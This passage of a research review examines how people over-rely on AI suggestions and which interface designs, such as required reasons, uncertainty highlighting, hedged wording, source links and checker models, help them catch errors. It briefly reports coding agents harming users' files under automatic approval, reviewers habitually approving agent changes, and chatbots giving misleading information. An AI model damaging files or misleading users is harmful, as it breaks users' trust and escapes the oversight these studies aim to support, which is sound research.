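Students who wrote reasons were significantly less likely to adopt each of the four flawed suggestions. They adopted slightly more of the sound ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The d′ values, which measure how well students told flawed suggestions from sound ones, were calculated for this report by applying the earlier formula to the average rejection rates. With written reasons, these were 59% for flawed suggestions and 14% for sound ones, compared with 35% and 19% without. The d′ values are rough because averages hide differences between students, but they suggest that writing reasons made students better at telling the suggestions apart and not just more suspicious.

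Even so, many reasons were shallow. For all four flaws, the most common reason for accepting was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Some students repeated the benefits the AI had claimed, and some wrote the same few words for every flawed suggestion.

Students also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Only 14 of the 64 mentioned a factual problem with the fabricated theory. Another 18 rejected it only because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. These students might well have accepted a fictitious theory that supported their argument, which is the kind a writer is most likely to want. More students, 22, pointed out the flawed reasoning in the illogical conclusion. They could find that flaw by thinking about the suggestion, but they had to know the field or look the theory up to discover that it didn't exist.

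Writing reasons took students extra time, and being asked for them may have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues argue that a hint alone would also have made students reject more of the sound suggestions, which didn't happen. To separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of time, the researchers propose asking another group to write something of similar length that doesn't evaluate the suggestions.

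The 65% and 41% are adoption rates, not survival rates, because a student might still have noticed a mistake and removed it from the revised draft. Tao and colleagues did not assess whether those drafts were better.

### The accept-all button

Tao and colleagues gave a third group of 62 students an interface that imitated commercial writing tools. Students could accept all eight suggestions, reject all of them or accept some. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" couldn't select more than one suggestion. The researchers therefore used only the students' first choice, and 32% chose to accept everything.

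That is almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight when they had to decide on each one separately. Tao and colleagues conclude that adding clicks doesn't by itself make people deliberate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) is more optimistic, listing an extra click and a disclaimer among the measures that can slow people down and reduce reliance. In the classroom, though, nearly a third of students accepted everything despite a disclaimer and eight separate decisions.

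But the lost data leave the value of item-by-item choice uncertain. With groups this small, the true difference in the share who accepted everything could be about 15 percentage points in either direction. Because of the error, it is also unknown how many flawed suggestions the third group would have adopted. Deciding on each suggestion separately might have helped the students who were willing to choose, even if it didn't help the others.

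### Questions about the AI's plan

Some AI tools now show a plan before they produce a long document. If the plan leaves out an important step, the document may too, so asking people about the plan could help them catch the error early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question in an online experiment with 214 people. Each participant reviewed five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance. Three of the plans contained planted errors (a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps), which carried over into the drafts.

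One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed, either by picking from a list or by writing an answer. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

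People who answered "what if" questions missed the most errors, and people who answered questions about assumptions missed the fewest. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. The paper's claim that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong, because the experiment didn't establish that they worked better than asking no questions.

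A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, seems to contradict the first. People given questions about assumptions correctly judged whether a draft contained an error 33% of the time, compared with 52% for people given no questions and 58% for people given "what if" questions. Before adjustment, people given questions about assumptions had done best. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were easier.

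One possible explanation is that the analysis counted wrong assessments as right ones. If so, the true figures would be 67%, 48% and 42%, which fits the unadjusted order. But this explanation isn't in the paper, and the published results aren't enough to settle whether the questions helped.

Dropouts may also have affected the comparison. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but only 45 people finished in the group given questions about assumptions, compared with 60 in the group given no questions. If the two groups started at about the same size, at least a quarter of the first group left, and those who stayed may have been more patient or careful.

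The researchers also asked people to rate how ready the draft was, before and after the questions. People who had answered questions about assumptions changed their ratings most often, but the differences between groups stopped being significant after adjustment. A changed rating also doesn't mean that fewer errors survive. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it would include someone who missed the error and decided the draft was better than they had first thought. Ghosh and colleagues say that changed ratings are not enough to show that a design works. The feedback is more informative because it shows whether people identified the error, but it doesn't give a survival rate either, because nobody corrected a draft.

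People rated the combination of both kinds of questions as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce missed errors.

### What the extra time buys

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who didn't accept everything took a median of 297 seconds to decide on eight suggestions when they had to write reasons, and 121 seconds when they didn't. The requirement led students to adopt about one fewer flawed suggestion on average, so avoiding each flaw took roughly three extra minutes.

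If only 5% of the suggestions had been flawed instead of half, and writing reasons had the same effect, it would take about half an hour of extra work to avoid one flaw. That might be worthwhile to keep a fictitious case out of a court filing, but not to avoid a badly placed paragraph. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so avoiding each flaw could take even longer.

Spending more time on a decision doesn't always improve it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of presenting a language model's advice. People spent much longer when they had to work out the answer from the advice, but a simple disclaimer had the clearest benefit and added little time. In the classroom study, many students still accepted AI output carelessly despite a disclaimer, but all of them saw it, so Tao and colleagues couldn't measure whether it had helped.

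The timing of the delay may also matter. People can use a pause after the AI's answer to check it, but while waiting for the answer they can only work on the problem themselves. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested delays before and after the AI's advice. When people's trust was low, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice did little to improve their decisions. When trust was high, a ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate. These results don't directly compare the two delays, because the message was meant to stop distrustful people from ignoring good advice, and the pause was meant to stop trusting people from following bad advice.

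Closer checking can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people worked through the AI's reasoning one step at a time. This could help when the advice was misleading, but people who made a mistake on a step sometimes rejected advice they should have followed.

### After the first session

The meal experiment took people about 15 minutes on average, the students' task fitted into a class, and the experiment on plans took about an hour. These sessions were too short to show whether people start clicking through an extra step once it is no longer new. A student who has written hundreds of reasons, for example, might type "worth adding" without reading the suggestion. A trial to measure this would need to plant occasional errors over several weeks and compare catch rates at the beginning and end.

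Coding agents often have to ask programmers for permission before running a command or changing a file. Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and later reviews of changes that coding agents proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes proposed by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI changes had not become smaller, so size does not explain the rise either.

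Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely approved changes out of habit as their workload grew. Reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive, which they interpret as more time in the queue and less time spent inspecting code. Reviewers could also have learned which agents to trust, or the agents' work could have improved. The approval rate doesn't show whether more errors got through, and nobody randomly assigned reviewers to a different process.

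People can also skip the approval step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that coding agents had caused with users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among the 80, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files, so even a careful user would have had trouble judging it.

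Users who turn on automatic approval may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from approving every step to watching for problems.

A step that slows acceptance could do more harm than good if enough people avoid it. Suppose a writing tool starts asking for reasons, and the people who comply adopt 41% of flawed suggestions instead of 65%, as in the classroom. The rest get annoyed and switch to a setting that accepts every suggestion. If more than about 41% of users switch, users overall will adopt more flawed suggestions than before.

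These interfaces may annoy users. One of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed said the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process", and another described the questions about assumptions as more annoying than helpful. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist forcing designs, and suggest using them only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

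In an invented example, an AI makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them flawed. Asking the reader to give a reason for each decision would take about 37 extra minutes at the students' pace and prevent the adoption of 2.4 flawed suggestions on average. If the software could pick out 20 suggestions that included 6 of the flawed ones, asking about only those would take about 7 minutes and prevent 1.4, which is about three times as many per minute. This gain depends on the software being able to tell which suggestions are likely to be wrong.

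## Interfaces that show where the AI may be wrong

Asking people to justify every choice takes a lot of time if most of the AI's suggestions are sound. An interface could instead point to the parts most likely to be wrong. It might shade doubtful words, phrase an answer less confidently, link to sources or display another model's objections. This helps only if the signal appears mostly on errors and people respond by checking what it marks.

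### Shading uncertain code

A language model writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or symbols. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the surrounding text, so software can shade the tokens that had a low probability. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this shading helped 30 programmers correct code from Codex.

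A low probability may just mean that there were several good options. If "total", "result", "answer" and "value" would all work as a variable's name, and each has a probability of 25%, the software may shade whichever one the model picks. But it would leave an error unshaded if the model gave it a probability of 95%. In an example from the paper, the software shaded a function's name, while the real error was a 1 that should have been −1.

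The alternative was to predict which tokens a programmer would need to change. The researchers had nine other programmers correct Codex's code, with six working on each task. They used the share who edited a token as its predicted chance of being edited, so a token that five of the six changed scored 83%.

Programmers in the main experiment finished faster and made more targeted edits when these predictions were highlighted. Shading code by token probability had no benefit over plain code on a variety of measures.

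The predicted edits were unusually good because they were based on corrections people had already made to the same code. A commercial tool would have to learn from edits to other programs and would probably be less accurate. All of Codex's answers in the experiment contained errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether highlighting makes people break correct code. Faster work and more targeted edits also don't show how many errors survived.

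### Colours in search answers

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) adapted highlighting to AI search in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. In their first experiment, 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the most cargo space relative to length. They used either an ordinary search engine or a tool running on GPT-3.5.

The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the AI tended to give its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomier car look like the smaller one. People with the AI tool worked faster and were about as accurate as people without it when its information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

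In a second experiment, some people also saw colours marking information the AI was less confident in. These people spotted wrong information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures hardly changed.

Highlighting low-confidence output may work better for car measurements than for code, because low confidence in a variable name may only mean that several names would work, while a car has one correct cargo space. The reader also knows which figure to look up. But a model that consistently confuses two measurements could still give the wrong one with high confidence, so the error would not be highlighted.

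*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also tested highlighting of uncertain tokens, with less encouraging results. In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. Blanchard and colleagues report that the highlighting reduced over-reliance in at least some versions but generally didn't make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In a logic question, the mistake may lie in how the steps fit together, so highlighting a single word might not reveal it.

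### Errors that the software leaves unmarked

If people treat unmarked text as safe, they may be less likely to catch an unmarked error than if the interface had marked nothing. Similarly, the breast-screening readers in Sánchez's review missed many more cancers when a tool failed to mark them than when they worked without it.

Marks can still reduce the total number of surviving errors if the software marks enough of them. Let u be the catch rate without any marks, m the catch rate for marked errors, and n the catch rate for errors the software leaves unmarked. The share of errors that the software needs to mark is then:

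break-even share = (u − n) / (m − n)

For the breast-screening readers, u was 71% and n was 39%. If they had caught 95% of marked cancers (an invented figure), the tool would have had to mark at least 57% of all cancers to avoid doing harm. This assumes the readers would find marked and unmarked cancers equally easy to detect without the tool. If the tool mainly marks obvious cancers, it would have to mark a larger share of all cancers.

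### Hedged wording

A model can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how people react to different phrases. Participants in a trivia task could rely on the model's answer or look up the answer themselves.

| Words before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
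| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance. But people clearly responded to strong hedges. About two-thirds of them accepted an answer that expressed no doubt, such as one beginning "I would answer it's".

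If a model said "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before every answer, people would accept very few wrong answers, but they would have to look up nearly all the right ones. Hedging saves work only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that how confident a model sounds doesn't necessarily reflect whether its claims are true.

To find out whether hedging helps, researchers need to measure how accurate people's answers are as well as how much they rely on the AI. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both when they compared first-person and impersonal hedges in a search tool for medical questions. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people were better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when its wording matched its internal confidence.

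### Explanations

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. The highlighted route in the maze experiments did this, because anyone could see where it went through a wall. A paragraph explaining a diagnosis may not make the diagnosis easier to verify. The image explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did little to stop clinicians from following wrong predictions.

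Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People also asked fewer follow-up questions and thought the answers were better. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, which a reader can find without being an expert.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats: one diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

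| | One diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Right diagnoses not followed | 10–19% | 12–25% | 6–9% |

The last two rows show ranges because the paper reports separate figures for right and wrong explanations. Only the 12.2-point improvement was statistically significant.

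The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. They followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with the list, but about as many as when they saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation. They followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%). If they had been using the reasoning to test the diagnosis, they should have followed fewer right diagnoses when the reasoning was wrong. Perhaps they mostly compared the diagnosis with the scan.

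Part of the improvement came from GPT-4 itself. It got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups. The reasoning group still did significantly better after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

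The list had the worst results. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in four of those the right diagnosis wasn't on the list. The researchers suggest that five named options can look complete, so doctors are less likely to think of a sixth. However, the figures for wrong diagnoses are based on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats.

### Source links

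A source link can help readers check an answer without having to trust an explanation. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Blanchard and colleagues attribute this to easier checking.

The analyst in the earlier example needed 6 minutes to check a summary of a customer call, so checking was worthwhile only if more than 6.25% of summaries were wrong. If each claim linked to the right moment in the recording and checking took 2 minutes, that threshold would fall to about 2.1%. With 5% of summaries wrong, she would start checking again, and 10 errors per 1,000 summaries would survive instead of 50.

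Links to sources help readers catch errors only if they open them, and few of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review measured whether people checked the sources. If fewer people accept a wrong answer when it comes with sources, they may have read the sources, or the sources may just have looked unconvincing. Sources could also reassure people who never open them.

A link can also lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that AI search answers sometimes differ from the sources they cite, and that the links are often small footnotes. These mismatches are harder to catch than fabricated references.

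Recording people's behaviour could show where they fail to check an AI's answers. In a study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), 77 people did quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and start without first understanding the task. Some hesitated over a false claim and then accepted it, so prompting people to doubt an answer isn't always enough.

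### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help anyone find a particular error. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), such a warning did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that a more direct warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in AI, but that specific false claims still influenced them.

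Blanchard and colleagues review research relevant to advisors that organizations offer, such as customer service chatbots. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they cover. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* is a partial exception, because a disclaimer reduced over-reliance in that study.

More specific warnings seem to work better. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found that telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them detect its errors in three kinds of task. A doctor warned that an AI medical scribe often confuses drugs with similar names would at least know what to check. But the organization has to know where its system fails and update the warning when the model changes.

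A company may also remain responsible for its chatbot's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Calling an AI an employee

Some companies give AI agents names and job titles. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented an AI as an employee. Several staff at BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, worked on the study.

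*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind this claim, reports a more limited result. The researchers asked managers in finance and human resources to review up to five documents in 20 minutes, with errors planted in each. The documents were identical, but the researchers told some managers that they came from an AI tool, others that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee the managers supervised, and others that they came from Alex, a human employee.

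Among the 813 managers analyzed, the label had no significant average effect on any main outcome. Managers who thought an AI tool had written the drafts caught 41% of the planted errors, and the other two groups did about as well.

The difference appeared only among the 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organizational charts. They caught 37% of the errors when the author was labeled an AI tool and about 30% when it was labeled an AI employee. The share of their flags that marked real errors was also about 8 percentage points lower with the employee label, so they were reviewing less accurately and not just flagging less. If the 23% also applies to the managers in the analysis, there were only about 60 of them for each label, so the result needs repeating. BCG's summary does not mention that the difference appeared only in this group.

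These managers also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an interview with a manager whose organization has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

With the AI employee label, participants were also 22 percentage points more likely to request a second review, even though an unnecessary request would cost them. The experiment ended before anyone carried out those reviews, so it doesn't show whether more errors would have reached the final documents. A second reviewer might have caught some errors that the first one missed, but the review would have taken up a colleague's time.

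### A second model as a checker

Another model can check a draft for errors before a person reads it. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, tested this on AI-drafted replies to patients. One version of their checker received the patient's message, the draft and some information from the medical record. Another also received up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. A physician then labelled the errors in 100 drafts.

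| | Basic checker | Checker with past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 30 of 102 | 59 of 102 |
| Errors missed | 72 | 43 |
| False alarms | 102 | 75 |

The checker that saw past replies clearly did better, but more than half of its flags were still false alarms. It flagged privacy or security problems in seven drafts, and the physician found none there. The physician found at least one error in 57 drafts, but this checker flagged only 36 drafts, so at least 21 faulty drafts had no flag.

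These figures depend on one physician's judgement. The researchers also chose the 100 drafts so that about half had flagged errors, which means the share of false alarms could differ in daily use.

The checker found 58% of the errors, just above the 57% needed to break even in the breast-screening example. If clinicians responded to its flags as those readers responded to marks, it would barely change the number of surviving errors. But clinicians could easily respond differently, and Chen and colleagues did not test how they edited the drafts after seeing the flags. After many false alarms, for example, clinicians might start ignoring the flags.

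The checker may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft, as Copilot did when Mousavi and colleagues asked it to improve the security of code written with its help. Using a different model won't always solve this, since Litvak's AI reviewers all missed the same seven planted errors. A reader who then treats the second model's failure to flag a problem as independent confirmation double counts the evidence, as the radiologists in Moehring's study did.

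How the checker presents possible errors could also matter. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI comments attached to specific passages with comments in a chat window. With attached comments, writers made more targeted revisions and felt more in control, though the work took more mental effort. Writers might also make targeted revisions in response to false alarms, so these results don't show that the final texts had fewer errors.

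### Errors kept and good output lost

The table compares the signals' effects on flawed and sound output.

| Signal | Flawed output kept | Sound output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Colours in AI search | Less | Probably little, since overall accuracy rose |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | Almost none | Almost all needs looking up |
| Explanations in question answering | More | Less |
| Step-by-step reasoning, compared with one diagnosis | About the same | Slightly less |
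| List of five, compared with one diagnosis | Much more | Slightly more |
| Source links | Less | Unclear |
| General warning to medical students | No clear change | No clear change |
| "AI employee" label, where charts list AI agents | More | Possibly more, since more flags were wrong |

The table leaves out code highlighting and the automatic checker because the studies of them don't show both outcomes in finished work. The other studies used very different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the signals.

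A warning or hedge that appears mainly on wrong answers could help readers tell wrong answers from right ones, an ability that signal detection theory measures as d′. If it appears on every answer, it mostly just shifts their threshold for doubting an answer.

The radiology figures give a rough d′ of 1.4 to 2.0 for one diagnosis, 1.8 to 2.1 for step-by-step reasoning, and at most about 0.8 for the list. The first two ranges overlap, so the reasoning may not have made radiologists any better at recognising GPT-4's mistakes. Hospitals might still prefer step-by-step reasoning, because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes with it.
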